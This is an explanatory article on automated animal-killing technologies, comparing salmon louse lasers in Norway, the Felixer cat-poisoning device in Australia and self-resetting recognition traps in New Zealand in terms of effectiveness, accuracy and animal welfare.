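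Every treatment needs a prescription from a fish health professional, and official guidelines set thresholds for the fish's condition before, during and after it. In principle, the professional can therefore refuse a treatment on welfare grounds. But in a 2025 survey by the professional association Tekna, one in three respondents feared losing work if they disagreed with a farmer about the need to delouse.

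### Fewer deaths, more treatments

In 2025, 54.8 million farmed salmon died in Norwegian sea cages, according to Moldal and colleagues. The annual risk of death was 14.2%, down from 15.4% in 2024 and 16.7% in 2023. Fish Farming Expert's *Norway reports another six months with a decline in fish mortality* puts the figure at 5.8% for the first half of 2026, down from 7.3% a year earlier. The government's target is about 5% for a full year.

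Companies that share their records, which cover nearly half of all salmon sites, attributed 33.5% of deaths in 2025 to physical injury, though not all of these injuries came from delousing. Deaths fell in a year when treatments without medicine rose by 24%, so delousing can't be the only important cause. Pancreas disease and winter ulcers both became less common, which probably helped. Mortality figures don't capture the pain of fish that survived treatment, some of which went through several.

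### How a laser finds a louse

Stingray Marine Solutions, a company in Oslo, is the main maker of the lasers. Its unit hangs from a buoy inside the cage, at any depth down to 25 metres, and can turn to face the fish. Stingray Marine Solutions' *Technology* describes 450-nanometre blue lamps that make lice stand out against the salmon's skin.

The unit has to know both where a louse is and how far away it is. Its stereo cameras view the same fish from slightly different positions, so the louse appears at a different point in each picture. The closer it is, the larger the shift:

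distance = focal length × gap between cameras ÷ shift between pictures

If a hypothetical pair of cameras is 10 cm apart, with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a louse whose position shifts by 100 pixels between the two images is 1 metre away. If the shift is 200 pixels, the louse is 50 cm away.

When software trained on images of lice classifies a spot on a salmon as a likely louse, the laser fires a short pulse at it as the fish swims past. The laser can fire up to five times a second, day and night. *Salmon lice survive the straight shooter*, by Bui, Geitung and colleagues, gives its effective range as about 1.5 metres, so it can't reach fish on the far side of the cage.

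The unit is designed to kill lice. Its design accounts for the salmon's welfare mainly through a hard limit on where the laser may shoot, since the software is supposed to recognise and avoid the fish's eyes. The designers must also set the confidence threshold at which the laser fires. With a low threshold, it will hit more lice but also more bare skin, and perhaps some eyes that the software has mistaken for lice. Bui and colleagues had no data on how often the laser fired at anything other than lice.

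### Do the lasers work?

Bui and colleagues tested the lasers on a commercial farm in western Norway in the winter of 2018–19. Three of the farm's six cages had two lasers each, and the other three had none. Each cage held about 160,000 salmon. All six were snorkel cages, in which a net keeps the salmon below the surface water where many lice larvae drift, and a tube lets them swim up for air. The farming company helped pay for the trial and employed one of the researchers, but the laser's maker did not run the trial.

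After 54 days, the lasers had made no detectable difference.

| | With lasers | Without lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile lice per fish | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Adult female lice per fish | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Salmon that died | 0.98% | 1.05% |

On the final count, the cage with the most laser activity averaged about 29,000 pulses a day. If every pulse had killed a louse, the lasers would have removed between 4% and 38% of the lice each day. Even at 4% a day, they would have removed 89% of the lice over 54 days if no new lice had arrived. The researchers think most pulses either missed or failed to kill, and they found a few lice that were still alive and attached despite what looked like laser burns.

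Fletcher reports in *Stingray defends louse laser's track record* that the company's general manager called the results "misleading". The trial was short, took place on one farm and used an unusual type of cage. The number of lasers may matter more, since each one in the trial covered about 80,000 fish, while the November 2026 figures work out to one laser for every 32,000.

The best evidence for lasers comes from *Control of salmon lice through optical delousing in commercial salmonid aquaculture* (Worm, Bulla and colleagues, 2025), which analysed public records from the whole Norwegian coast for 2023. Three of its four authors worked for Stingray, which makes the lasers. Their conference summary, *Control of Parasitic Salmon Lice Lepeophtheirus salmonis through Optical Laser-Delousing*, reports that at a sea temperature of 10 °C, a site without lasers had a 10.1% chance of needing another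 treatment in any week, compared with 5.06% for a site with lasers. Over a year at that temperature, this would mean about 5.3 treatment weeks without lasers and 2.6 with them.

The comparison can't show how much of this large difference the lasers caused, because farmers chose whether to install them. Those who did may have had better sites, more money or more interest in prevention, and the comparison adjusted only for temperature. Tolerating more lice doesn't explain the difference, since lice counts were no higher at the laser sites.

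Industry experience falls between the findings of the two studies. Among 48 people who described using lasers in the Veterinary Institute's survey, many said the lasers worked when there were few lice, especially against adult females, and could postpone other treatments. The lasers reportedly worked less well when infection was heavy or algae clouded the water. A new trial that randomly assigned lasers to ordinary cages, in the numbers farms use today, would resolve much of the uncertainty about how well they work.

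### Do they hurt the fish?

Bui and colleagues also scored 607 salmon on ten signs of welfare, including the condition of their skin, fins and eyes, and found no overall effect from the lasers. Seven fish had severe eye problems, and five of them came from cages with lasers. If lasers made no difference, five or more of the seven would come from those cages by chance about 23% of the time, so this was weak evidence of harm.

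The lasers now look a little more worrying for fish welfare. Moldal and colleagues describe early results from ContrlLaser, a Norwegian research project, which found significantly more bleeding in the eyes of salmon in commercial cages with lasers, though most cases were mild. Some fish health workers also report seeing severe cataracts in one eye at laser sites, and fish avoiding the beam. Nobody has yet established that the lasers caused the cataracts, and the researchers planned more tests for 2026.

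A salmon with a mildly bloodshot eye is probably better off than one that has had several hot-water or brushing treatments. Blindness in one eye would be a much more serious harm. The comparison depends on how many fish the lasers injure and how many treatments they prevent, and neither number is well known.

### A farm just above its limit

A hypothetical farm has a million salmon with an average of 0.55 adult female lice per fish in September, when the limit is 0.5. It could treat all its fish with warm water, which would remove 80% of the lice and kill 1% of the salmon. Or it could rely on its lasers, which are already running and kill 4% of the adult female lice each day.

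New adult females also appear every day as younger lice mature. Ignoring natural deaths,

daily change in lice per fish = new lice per fish − 4% × lice per fish

If 0.015 new lice per fish appear each day, the lasers at first kill more than that, because 4% of the starting average of 0.55 lice per fish is 0.022 a day. The average falls to 0.5 after about eight days.

| | Warm water now | Lasers only |
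|---|---|---|
| Adult females per fish the next day | about 0.11 | about 0.54 |
| Within the limit? | yes | no, for about eight days |
| Salmon crowded and pumped | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Salmon killed by treatment | 10,000 | 0 |
| Salmon with eye injuries from lasers | some, if the lasers stay on | some |

The lice limit depends only on the first two rows. The farmer has a financial reason to care about the 10,000 deaths, but a treatment that killed 50,000 would still meet the limit. The limit also doesn't measure pain among the survivors.

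The harsher choice would benefit wild fish, however, because a farm with 0.11 adult female lice per fish instead of 0.54 would release roughly a fifth as many larvae. Regulators could give farms with falling lice counts an extra week or two in autumn, when the main smolt migration is over, but the delay would still harm some wild trout.

Where infection is heavier, lasers alone can't keep lice below the limit of 0.5 per fish. If 0.025 new lice per fish appear each day, lasers that kill 4% of lice each day can only hold the average at 0.025 ÷ 0.04 = 0.625. The farm still has to treat its fish, but lasers make treatment less frequent. Lice take about 35 days to climb from 0.11 back to 0.5 with lasers, compared with 16 days without them, so the salmon would need treatment less than half as often. A farmer who wants to spare the salmon treatment therefore needs to have lasers running well before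 the count reaches the limit.

### A quota for lice and a price on deaths

In spring 2025 the Norwegian government proposed replacing limits on the quantity of fish with quotas for the lice larvae that farms release, and adding a levy linked to mortality. A majority in parliament supported the general direction but postponed the most far-reaching measures pending further studies. In June 2025 WeAreAquaculture reported that the new regulation would take effect within two to four years. Norway's Institute of Marine Research has since advised on an acceptable level of emissions. Its article *Lusekvote* (2026) says in its headline that the amount of lice must fall, and that the size of the reduction depends on the choice of technology.

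The present limit applies per fish, so a farm that doubles its stock may have twice as many lice and still comply. A quota would fix this weakness. The farm would have to keep fewer lice on each fish, which it could do with lasers, closed cages or a smaller stock. But it could also use more hot water and brushing, so a quota by itself might make things worse for farmed salmon.

The levy is meant to discourage this. It would work like a welfare weight, adding a cost for every salmon that dies. In the invented example, a levy of 20 kroner per fish would add 200,000 kroner to the price of the warm-water treatment and make lasers more attractive. But the levy would add nothing to the price of a treatment that hurt a million fish and killed none.

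Farmers could also reduce recorded deaths without improving the fish's lives. Some already bring in slaughter vessels during delousing to kill salmon too weak to survive the treatment. This can spare those fish a slow death, but Moldal and colleagues report concerns that it hides true mortality and makes farms more willing to treat weakened fish. If the levy left out fish killed this way, farmers would have a financial reason to use the vessels more often.

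## The Felixer, a device that recognises and poisons feral cats

The Felixer is an Australian device that kills feral cats. There is little doubt that cats can suffer, whereas the lice that salmon lasers kill may feel nothing. The device stands beside a track, recognises passing cats and squirts them with poison, which they swallow when they lick their fur. Conservation workers use it to protect native wildlife, and its inventors also wanted to reduce the suffering involved in killing cats.

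Feral cats live and breed in the wild without depending on people. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) cites an estimate that cats in Australia, including pets and strays, kill 2.5 billion native animals a year. *Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest* (Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues, 2023) reports that feral cats affect more than 100 threatened species. Bilbies, which are long-eared burrowing marsupials, can recover well inside fenced reserves once people have removed every cat. Outside the fences, cats are hard to control because they prefer live prey and often ignore poisoned meat.

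### From a passing animal to a dose of poison

*Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that used lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. Two activation beams crossed the track at the height of a cat's body, with one blocking beam above them and another below. The device fired only if an animal broke both activation beams at once without breaking either blocking beam.

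This arrangement selected animals 23 to 46 cm tall and more than 25 cm long, with at least 6 cm of clear space under the belly. People and standing kangaroos are too tall, while wombats and possums are too low to the ground. The software also checked speed. Cats and foxes usually took 0.25 to 0.6 seconds to get from the first activation beam to the second, whereas kangaroos and wallabies were usually slower or faster. The device didn't fire if the animal was walking at too sharp an angle for the gel to hit its flank.

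Newer units add a camera and image-recognition software. Each shot now contains 8 mg of the poison 1080, down from 12 mg in the early trials, according to the NFCFMC Program's *Feral cat management tool*, guidance for Australian land managers. The device photographs every animal that crosses its beams, resets itself after firing and runs on solar power. Pets can wear Bluetooth tags that switch the device off as they approach.

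Before loading any poison, staff must run the device for at least two weeks in photo-only mode, in which it records what it would have fired at. This matters because Reardon-Smith reports that lidar units designed for the desert fired on bush turkeys, koalas, wallabies and lambs when used in wetter country. A bush turkey is a large bird that walks on the ground, so its readings from a few laser beams can closely resemble a cat's. The makers added the camera to deal with such mistakes, but staff still have to train the software at each new site, often for several months. One national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

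Accuracy also depends on how carefully somebody prepares the ground. In the early trials, the software misclassified 21 of 218 passing tammar wallabies as targets, mostly at one site where a rock blocked the bottom beam. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in a tropical rainforest repeatedly drag a shovel over the earth to level it.

### Why many native animals tolerate 1080

The poison 1080, or sodium fluoroacetate, occurs naturally in some Australian plants. Native animals that evolved alongside these plants can tolerate much larger doses than cats and foxes, which Europeans introduced. The number of shots an animal would have to swallow for an even chance of dying is

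shots = body weight × lethal dose per kg ÷ 8 mg

The figures below apply this formula to the weights and doses that Read and colleagues list.

| Animal | Weight (kg) | Lethal dose (mg per kg) | Shots of 8 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | 4.7 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Feral cat | 4.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Brush-tailed possum | 2.6 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Dingo | 16 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Tammar wallaby | 6 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
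| Bilby | 1.5 | 15 | 2.8 |
| Red kangaroo | 30 | 3.2 | 12 |
| Brush-tailed bettong | 1.3 | 100 | 16 |

One shot contains almost five times the dose that would kill half the cats that swallowed it. It would also kill most possums, dingoes or tammar wallabies that swallowed it all, so tolerance doesn't protect every native animal. Tolerance can also vary within a species. In *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*, Chambers, Wayne and colleagues calculate that a tammar wallaby in Western Australia would need to swallow about eight shots to get a lethal dose, probably because the plants that contain the poison are common there.

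Wallabies and large birds groom themselves less thoroughly than cats, so they would probably swallow only part of a shot, which gives them some added protection. The safety of a dingo or pet dog depends mainly on where staff put the device and whether it fires. In areas that protect dingoes, the national guidance forbids using the poison where they are raising pups.

### What the field trials found

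In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) report the most successful trial, which used 20 devices for six weeks in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in South Australia. In *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) report running up to nine devices over 30 months in the Strzelecki Desert in New South Wales, totalling 4,642 trap nights (one device working for one night). Wayne and colleagues held four trials in the jarrah forests of Western Australia.

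| | Fenced paddock | Strzelecki Desert | Jarrah forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing cats fired on or identified as targets | 77% | 20.3–43.9% | 31–42% |
| The same for non-targets | 0 of 1,024 | 11 of about 16,280 | 0.02–0.7% |
| Effect on cats | fell from about 48 to 17 | 58% less activity than outside | clear fall at one site of four |

Cat tracks fell by 73% in the paddock but hardly changed in a neighbouring paddock without Felixers. This is good evidence that the devices killed most of the cats, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The fence kept new cats out, and few land managers could afford 20 devices for such a small area.

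The absence of wrong shots is also slightly weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The 1,024 non-target passes included 201 by vehicles, 30 by people and 246 that the researchers couldn't identify. Only one was by a bilby. Even if every pass had been an independent test, 1,024 passes without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%.

The much larger desert trial is better evidence of how often the devices make mistakes. They fired on nine kangaroos, one bilby and a tumbleweed. They also missed most of the cats, partly because the manufacturer had made the software more cautious since the earlier trials. Units with the new camera fired on 43.9% of cats and on nothing else, though they ran for only 601 trap nights. Cat activity was lower in the area with Felixers than in the open park next to it, but with only one area of each kind, the comparison can't rule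 out other causes.

In the jarrah forest, the devices detected more than 9,000 native animals and harmed none. Chambers and colleagues had reported that cat activity fell by 31% to 74% at three sites, but the later summary found a statistically significant reduction at only one of four. New cats can also quickly replace those that the devices kill, according to the later summary.

Two of the researchers on the paddock and desert trials, Read and Moseby, hold shares in the company that makes Felixers. Read founded the company and runs it without pay. Both helped to design the desert trial but did not collect or analyse its data on the devices.

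### Whose harm counts as failure

Moseby and colleagues decided in advance that Felixers would count as successful only if they fired on more than 60% of passing cats and fewer than 5% of passing non-targets. They set the 5% limit to provide assurance that people could use the devices safely near towns or threatened species.

A limit of 5% per pass would have allowed many wrong shots, because non-targets outnumbered cats in the paddock by about 24 to 1. Firing on 60% of the cats would have meant about 26 shots, and firing on 5% of everything else would have meant about 51. A device that shot two non-targets for every cat would therefore have been on the borderline of success. The national guidance now forbids using the poison if the device misidentifies more than 0.5% of non-targets in photo-only mode, a limit that would allow about five wrong shots under the same conditions. The less cautious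 mode that Wayne and colleagues tested had an error rate of 0.7%, which would exceed this limit.

The criterion sets a hard limit on harm to native animals, pets and people but does not include harm to cats, so a poison that took a week to kill would have passed as easily as one that took a minute. It has no equivalent of New Zealand's tests of how fast a trap kills, and no count of the cats that the gel hits but doesn't kill.

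The inventors considered cats' suffering earlier, when they chose the poison and the dose. Read and colleagues used far more 1080 than was needed to kill a cat because larger doses act sooner and kill faster. The criterion doesn't include speed of death, so a later change to a slower poison wouldn't have counted as a failure.

Target specificity still has some ethical value. If saving wildlife justifies killing cats, it doesn't justify killing a koala or a farm dog, whose death saves no wildlife. But a standard that covers only which animals are hurt doesn't address how badly the cats suffer, or whether enough wildlife survives as a result to justify that suffering.

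### How certain the device should be before firing

Suppose the software estimates the probability *p* that a passing animal is a cat. Killing a cat brings a benefit *B*, and shooting anything else has a cost *C*. Firing is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging this gives the firing rule:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of killing a cat is 1 and the harm of hitting another animal is 19, the device should fire only when the probability that its target is a cat is above 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95. At exactly 0.95, 20 shots would on average kill 19 cats, for a total benefit of 19, and hit one other animal, for a harm of 19.

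This version of the rule ignores the cat's suffering. If that suffering counts as 0.5, the net benefit of killing a cat falls to 0.5, and the threshold rises to 19 ÷ 19.5, or about 0.97. The threshold changes little even though the benefit has halved, because the harm of a wrong shot, at 19, is still much larger. A device that was 98% sure would fire in either case.

A cat's suffering therefore matters much less to the choice of threshold than to the decision to use the device at all. If the suffering is as large as the benefit, no degree of certainty that the target is a cat justifies firing. The benefit varies from place to place. Inside a fenced reserve, one cat can kill many rare animals and no other cat will replace it. In open forest where another cat soon moves in, the benefit might be only 0.4, and suffering of 0.5 would outweigh it even if the software never made a mistake.

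The lidar units don't calculate a probability, but choosing between their two modes still implies a judgement about how bad a wrong shot is. In the desert trial, conservative mode fired on about 21% of cats and 0.41% of kangaroos, while standard mode fired on about 41% and 2.25%. If 100 of each animal walk past, standard mode fires on about 20 more cats and 1.8 more kangaroos than conservative mode, or about 11 extra cats for every extra kangaroo. Choosing conservative mode to protect kangaroos makes sense only if hitting one is at least about 11 times as bad as letting a cat go.

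The state's parks service required conservative mode for the first 24 months of the trial. This seems far too cautious for kangaroos, because Pedler and colleagues calculate that an average female would have to swallow ten shots to receive a dose that kills half of such animals. The service may have been thinking of rarer species, or of how the public would react to mistakes by a new poisoning machine. Ideally, the weight given to a wrong shot would depend on which animals live nearby, and would be much greater near pet dogs than in a desert full of kangaroos.

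### How a cat dies of 1080

A cat's body converts 1080 into fluorocitrate, which stops cells from producing energy. *Acute Toxicity of Sodium Monofluoroacetate (1080) Baits to Feral Cats* (Eason and Frampton, 1991) reports on 38 cats that had eaten poisoned bait. At the higher doses, signs of poisoning began within one or two hours. The cats became disoriented and uncoordinated, and some cried out or vomited. They then lay lethargic and immobile for several hours before dying. All eight cats on the highest dose died within 24 hours, four of them in less than 12.

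A Felixer shot contains five times that highest dose, so it should kill faster. Read and colleagues filmed two cats in a pen after a device squirted them with 12 mg. Both were motionless within six hours and dead within ten, and the cameras recorded no frantic movement or other outward sign of distress. In the desert, tracking collars showed that four cats stopped moving between 1.5 and 7 hours after the device fired, or 3.4 hours on average.

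These times don't show how long the cats suffered. They include the delay before the poison takes effect, when a cat may feel normal, but a cat that has stopped moving may still be conscious. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group, describes tests on foxes in which the delay lasted about three and a half hours. The foxes were then ill for about 80 minutes, followed by a final 40 minutes in which they may have had little awareness. If cats are similar, the worst period lasts an hour or two, though nobody seems to have measured this in cats poisoned by a Felixer.

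Scientists also disagree about what the animals feel. Read and colleagues argue that fluorocitrate impairs the nerves and brain, and so reduces the ability to feel pain. Twigg and Parker (2010), in *Is sodium fluoroacetate (1080) a humane poison?*, similarly argue that pain requires working nerves, and that the time from swallowing the poison to death is a poor guide to suffering because it includes an initial delay. Sherley (2007), in an earlier paper with the same main title, warned against drawing conclusions from experiments on anaesthetised animals, since the anaesthetic changes both the signs of poisoning and the way cats die.

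RSPCA Australia's *What is the RSPCA's view on using 1080 for pest animal control?* concludes that 1080 is not humane. It cites Sherley's finding that animals are conscious during and between convulsions, so they can feel pain and fear. PETA's *'Horrific'* calls death from 1080 slow and agonising, drawing on interviews with people whose pets had eaten bait. Such accounts are a better guide to how 1080 affects dogs than cats, since Eason and Frampton expected violent hyperactivity in the cats they studied but saw much milder signs.

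People who have swallowed or inhaled 1080 provide some of the only direct testimony about how it feels. MAF Biosecurity New Zealand's *How humane are our pest control tools?* (2010) summarises a study of 38 patients in China, whose symptoms began with nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain, followed by anxiety, agitation and muscle spasms. A man who accidentally inhaled the powder went numb and lost consciousness within two and a half hours, but recalled no pain. The report's expert panel gave 1080 in feral cats a score of 6.5, towards the harmful end of a scale from 1 (least harm to welfare) to 8 (most), though it had little confidence in the data.

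### Compared with shooting, trapping and baiting

A well-placed shot to the head is kinder than a Felixer. It makes a cat unconscious at once, and an Australian panel gave it the best possible rating in PestSmart's *Control method* (2010). But the rating depends on the shooter being competent. The panel had no wounding rates for cats, so it looked at data on foxes. In one experiment with paper targets, even skilled shooters with rifles had a 10% chance of wounding per shot, although critics consider the study seriously flawed.

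Suppose the poison makes each cat suffer for 2 hours, while a shooter kills 90% of cats instantly and wounds the other 10%. Shooting then causes less suffering on average unless each wounded cat suffers as badly for more than 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 hours. Some wounded animals that escape may well suffer that long, so a good shooter would fire only when confident of a clean kill.

Shooting may also cost no more than using Felixers. Pedler and colleagues estimated that removing a cat cost A$274 to A$597 with Felixers and A$299 to A$571 with a professional shooter. But the Felixer works every night in all weather, and may poison cats that have learned to avoid people.

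Trapping compares badly with either method. *Implementing humane and responsible feral cat control* (Evans, 2018) reports that catching a cat in a cage, transporting it and giving it a lethal injection ranked as the least humane option assessed, even though the injection may be gentle. A trapped cat may spend hours confined before anyone comes. Traps also catch and injure other animals.

Poisoned bait can cause the same kind of death as a Felixer, but a cat may eat only part of a bait, whereas a Felixer gives a fixed dose. Other animals also eat many of the baits that cats leave. In Queensland, cats took 3.1% of the baits laid for them, and native mammals and birds ate enough to poison some of them. The best welfare argument for the Felixer is that replacing baits with it would probably reduce suffering overall, at least where it can control cats effectively. A cat also doesn't have to be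 hungry enough to eat carrion, as with baiting, or spend its last night in a cage, as with trapping.

### The case against killing cats this way

The comparison with baiting and trapping shows that the device can be kinder than some alternatives, but not that people should use it. The Invasive Species Council's *1080* describes large-scale killing of introduced animals as a painful necessity of conservation, but asks whether 1080 should remain a method of choice. Evans would require any programme to be justified, effective and as humane as possible, with ongoing checks on its results. By that standard, the jarrah forest trials provide weak support for routine use in open country, since at three of the four sites cats died without a clear fall in cat activity.

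Some harms also don't appear in the scores for how cats die. A nursing mother's death can leave her kittens to starve. PestSmart's rating for shooting leaves this out on the assumption that the shooter deals with the kittens, but a Felixer is unattended, so nobody is there to look for them. The firing rule also counts only the cat's suffering and not the years of life it loses, which some people would consider the greater harm. Killing the cat may spare its prey a painful death, but this benefit is easy to exaggerate because most of those animals would later die in some other way, often no more gently.

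Failed shots are another problem. Of nine collared cats that the desert devices fired on, three survived at first because of faults, and two of those died after a later shot. On 18 other occasions, staff hadn't loaded enough cartridges, so the device made a loud noise but released no poison. The noise probably did little lasting harm, but it may have taught cats to stay away. One male lived near the devices for another nine months without walking in front of one again.

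Using a different poison, para-aminopropiophenone (PAPP), might make the device more humane. PAPP reduces the oxygen that blood can carry, so the animal grows weak and loses consciousness. The New Zealand panel gave it 5.5 for cats, a point better than 1080, but members weren't sure how much breathlessness cats would feel, so their scores varied widely. RSPCA Australia prefers PAPP, and Evans has suggested using it in grooming traps.

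The usual objection to PAPP is that it endangers more native animals than 1080, which many of them tolerate. This is a serious problem with baits, which any animal can eat, but it matters less with a device that rarely fires at anything but a cat. Researchers would still have to check the danger to animals that scavenge the carcasses. The Felixer's accuracy now benefits only wildlife, but with PAPP it could also allow cats an easier death.

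## Automated traps and bait drones in New Zealand

New Zealand is trying to eradicate most of its introduced predator species, including feral cats. Its native birds and reptiles evolved alongside predators that hunted by sight, so many freeze when threatened. Freezing offers little protection against stoats and rats, and some of the birds can't fly away.

The government launched Predator Free 2050 in 2016 to eradicate the most harmful of these mammals by 2050. Its original targets were possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three species of rat. The current strategy, the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), adds feral cats and lists mice and hedgehogs for research.

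Money for the programme is tight, which makes labour-saving machines very attractive. 1News' *Key piece of Predator Free 2050 pest eradication programme culled* (2025) reports that the government closed the state-owned company behind many of the projects, expecting to save NZ$12.6 million over four years, and passed its work to the Department of Conservation. The New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) lists new grants of $10 million for Auckland, $5.5 million for Wellington and $3.9 million for Dunedin, where the project will test traps that use AI. But the department needs $207 million a year on top of a biodiversity budget of about $360 million to prevent extinctions, according to its *Public Speech at Lincoln University* (2026).

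### Traps that reset themselves

An ordinary kill trap catches one animal before somebody has to reset it. The AT220, made by NZ Autotraps, resets its spring with a small electric motor and puts out fresh bait by itself. Bay Bush Action, a conservation group that tested it in Northland, cites the maker's estimate of up to 100 firings and 12 months between services. Another self-resetting trap, the Goodnature A24, uses a canister of carbon dioxide to drive a striker at the animal's head.

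The AT220 switches off during the day to protect native birds, but RNZ (2025) points out that two native parrots, the kākā and kea, also come out at night, so a newer version, the AT520-AI, has a camera. Its developers told the NZ Herald that the software classifies each picture in about a twentieth of a second and arms the trap only when it identifies a target species.

The Department of Conservation's *AI traps for Heaphy a first for DOC* (2026) describes 35 traps with recognition software around huts on a popular walking track, and another 40 to protect rare snails. Rangers need to visit these traps once a year, whereas they had to check the old ones every one to four months.

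Drones that drop bait are less advanced. The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 science and innovation* describes one in development that releases biodegradable pods, which break open on the ground and scatter several baits. It is meant for boundaries, cliffs and places where predators have returned. The department lists an earlier heavy-lift drone project as discontinued. Crewed aircraft still spread bait over large areas.

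### How to test a kill trap

New Zealand has a standard test for how quickly a trap kills. NAWAC (2019), the National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee, sets out the procedure in its Guideline 09:

1. Testers choose a species and decide in advance how many animals to use, with a minimum of ten. They fire the trap ten times at a dummy target.
2. They let a healthy animal get used to a pen, then leave it to approach the trap in its own time.
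3. If the trap strikes the head, neck or chest, they touch the animal's eyelid or blow on its eye, and record when it stops blinking. This is their proxy for unconsciousness.
4. If the trap strikes anywhere else, they kill the animal immediately. They also kill any animal that is still conscious after five minutes.

A Class A trap must make animals irreversibly unconscious within 30 seconds, and a Class B trap within three minutes. A trap tested on ten animals fails if it misses its limit with even one, but larger tests allow some failures. With 20 animals, a Class B trap can pass if up to three are still conscious after three minutes, provided no more than one is still conscious after five.

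Ten successes out of ten don't show that a trap always works, because a trap that fails on one animal in five would still pass about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). NAWAC designed the test with roughly this margin, to give 90% confidence that a passing trap meets the looser of the two time limits for at least 80% of animals.

In a July talk, *Testing the Welfare Performance of Kill Traps*, Morriss (2026), who runs many of the tests, says that nobody is legally required to use traps that meet the guideline. The government has banned some leghold traps but no kill traps. Since 2000, 57 of 129 tests, covering 69 trap models, have ended in a pass. The Department of Conservation tells its staff to prefer traps that have passed, but shops can sell traps that have not.

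Setting a limit on how long a trap may take to make an animal unconscious also involves a value judgement. *Mammal trapping*, a review of welfare standards, describes how international negotiators failed to agree on a limit.

### How the automated traps performed

Morriss (2024), in *Pen testing the kill efficacy of nine predator traps, 2023/24*, reports failures for both the AT220 and the A24.

| Trap and species | Animals | Time to unconsciousness | Result |
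|---|---|---|---|
| AT220, possums (2018) | 10 | all under 3 minutes | pass |
| AT220, feral cats | 2 | 77 seconds; the other stayed conscious | fail |
| AT220 after changes, feral cats | 5 | four between 38 and 103 seconds; the other stayed conscious | fail |
| A24 in a box, Norway rats | 2 | one died, time not measured; the other stayed conscious | fail |

The trap held both cats that stayed conscious firmly by the neck, but a notch in the bar left their airways open. The A24 hit the second rat on the paw and the side of the head, crushing the paw and stunning the rat, which could move freely again after 3 minutes 15 seconds. Morriss notes that nobody knows how often this happens in the wild, because injured rats leave the trap.

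There is better information about possums. In a 2020 field trial, AT220 traps killed 107 possums, but another 20 were still breathing when the trap reset, and escaped. That is a failure rate of 16%, although the trap had passed a ten-animal test on possums in 2018. A trap with that failure rate would have about an 18% chance of passing, so the 2018 result may have been luck. Animals may also approach traps differently in the wild.

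Some automated traps have done better. The A24 has passed for stoats, and a new self-resetting trap, the AT110, has passed for stoats and Norway rats.

### What is left for the software to decide

NAWAC's three minutes is a hard limit on suffering, but whether a trap meets it depends on the springs and bars, which determine how quickly a well-placed animal dies. The recognition software controls only whether the trap is armed for a particular animal. In a cattle collar, by contrast, software enforces the pulse limit.

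This arrangement prevents the operator from changing a setting to kill more animals but more slowly, and it lets testers check the hardware without understanding the software. But the limit protects animals only if the trap keeps working as it did in the test.

Software can also affect how an animal dies. After the AT220's first failure with cats, the manufacturer reshaped the notch and programmed the trap to wait 1.5 seconds before firing, to avoid catching cats by the paw. Morriss thinks the delay may have made the problem worse by giving animals time to move out of position. Under the guideline, a test result no longer applies if the trap is modified in a way that affects how it catches animals, so a software update that changes the timing should require a new test.

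The software still selects animals unreliably. BHMET, a trust that controls predators on Bluff Hill in the far south, checked about 2,500 pictures from its AT520-AI traps and found that the software had classified 67% correctly. Of the 304 pictures that showed a rodent or possum, it recognised only 105 as either. Some of these misses were harmless because most of the possums it overlooked were already dead in the trap.

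The software also mistook birds for rodents in 10 of roughly 1,565 pictures, or 0.6%. The trap needs two positive pictures before it arms, but a bird that looks like a mouse in one picture often does in the next. BHMET therefore leaves the recognition feature off and relies on the daytime shutdown. A trap still killed a waxeye, a small native bird, that entered before dawn.

Besides protecting birds, better software could improve welfare by leaving the trap unarmed for any species on which the trap had failed its test. The AT520-AI uses the same killing mechanism as the AT220, so it ought not to arm for cats until somebody fixes the notch. But the software that BHMET checked had no category for cats.

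### Harms outside the test

NAWAC's guideline covers only physical harm, not fear and distress, because the committee thought too little was known about how to measure them. It also doesn't count young that starve in a nest after their mother dies. A pass applies only to the species tested, although traps set for rats and possums regularly catch cats and hedgehogs.

Hedgehogs pose a particular problem for self-resetting traps. When Morriss opened an ordinary trap after three minutes, one apparently unconscious hedgehog began breathing again and was partly awake 15 minutes later. The trap passed after he changed the method to keep the animals under pressure for longer. A self-resetting trap must eventually release its catch, so for such animals the timing of the reset could matter as much as the force of the blow.

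Automation also makes failures harder to notice. *Traps for killing stoats (Mustela erminea)* describes how the law came to allow longer gaps between trap checks because kill traps were assumed to kill quickly, before anyone had tested whether a common stoat trap did. Yearly servicing relies on the same assumption. A trap's log may not reveal these failures, because it can count firings without recording whether the animal died. BHMET found that its older AT220 traps had reported about twice as many firings as took place.

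The guideline doesn't cover poison or gas, so it excludes the Spitfire, which squirts poison onto an animal's belly much as the Felixer does to cats, and a new trap that kills with carbon dioxide. The department says poisons must meet welfare standards too, but they don't have to meet this one. The three-minute limit therefore doesn't apply to a poison that takes days, though a trap fails if it leaves one rat in ten conscious for four minutes.

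### Fast traps and slow bait

Anticoagulants are the clearest example of a slow poison. They stop blood from clotting, so the animal bleeds internally. The department is funding research into spreading a rat bait called Double Tap from the air. The bait contains an anticoagulant and a second poison, cholecalciferol. Drones could in principle carry such baits.

| | Fast-killing trap | Anticoagulant bait dropped by drone |
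|---|---|---|
| Time to death | seconds or minutes, if the strike is good | days |
| Other animals at risk | those that enter while the trap is armed | those that eat the bait or a poisoned carcass |
| Area | small; about two traps per hectare in one trial | small or awkward sites; aircraft cover the rest |
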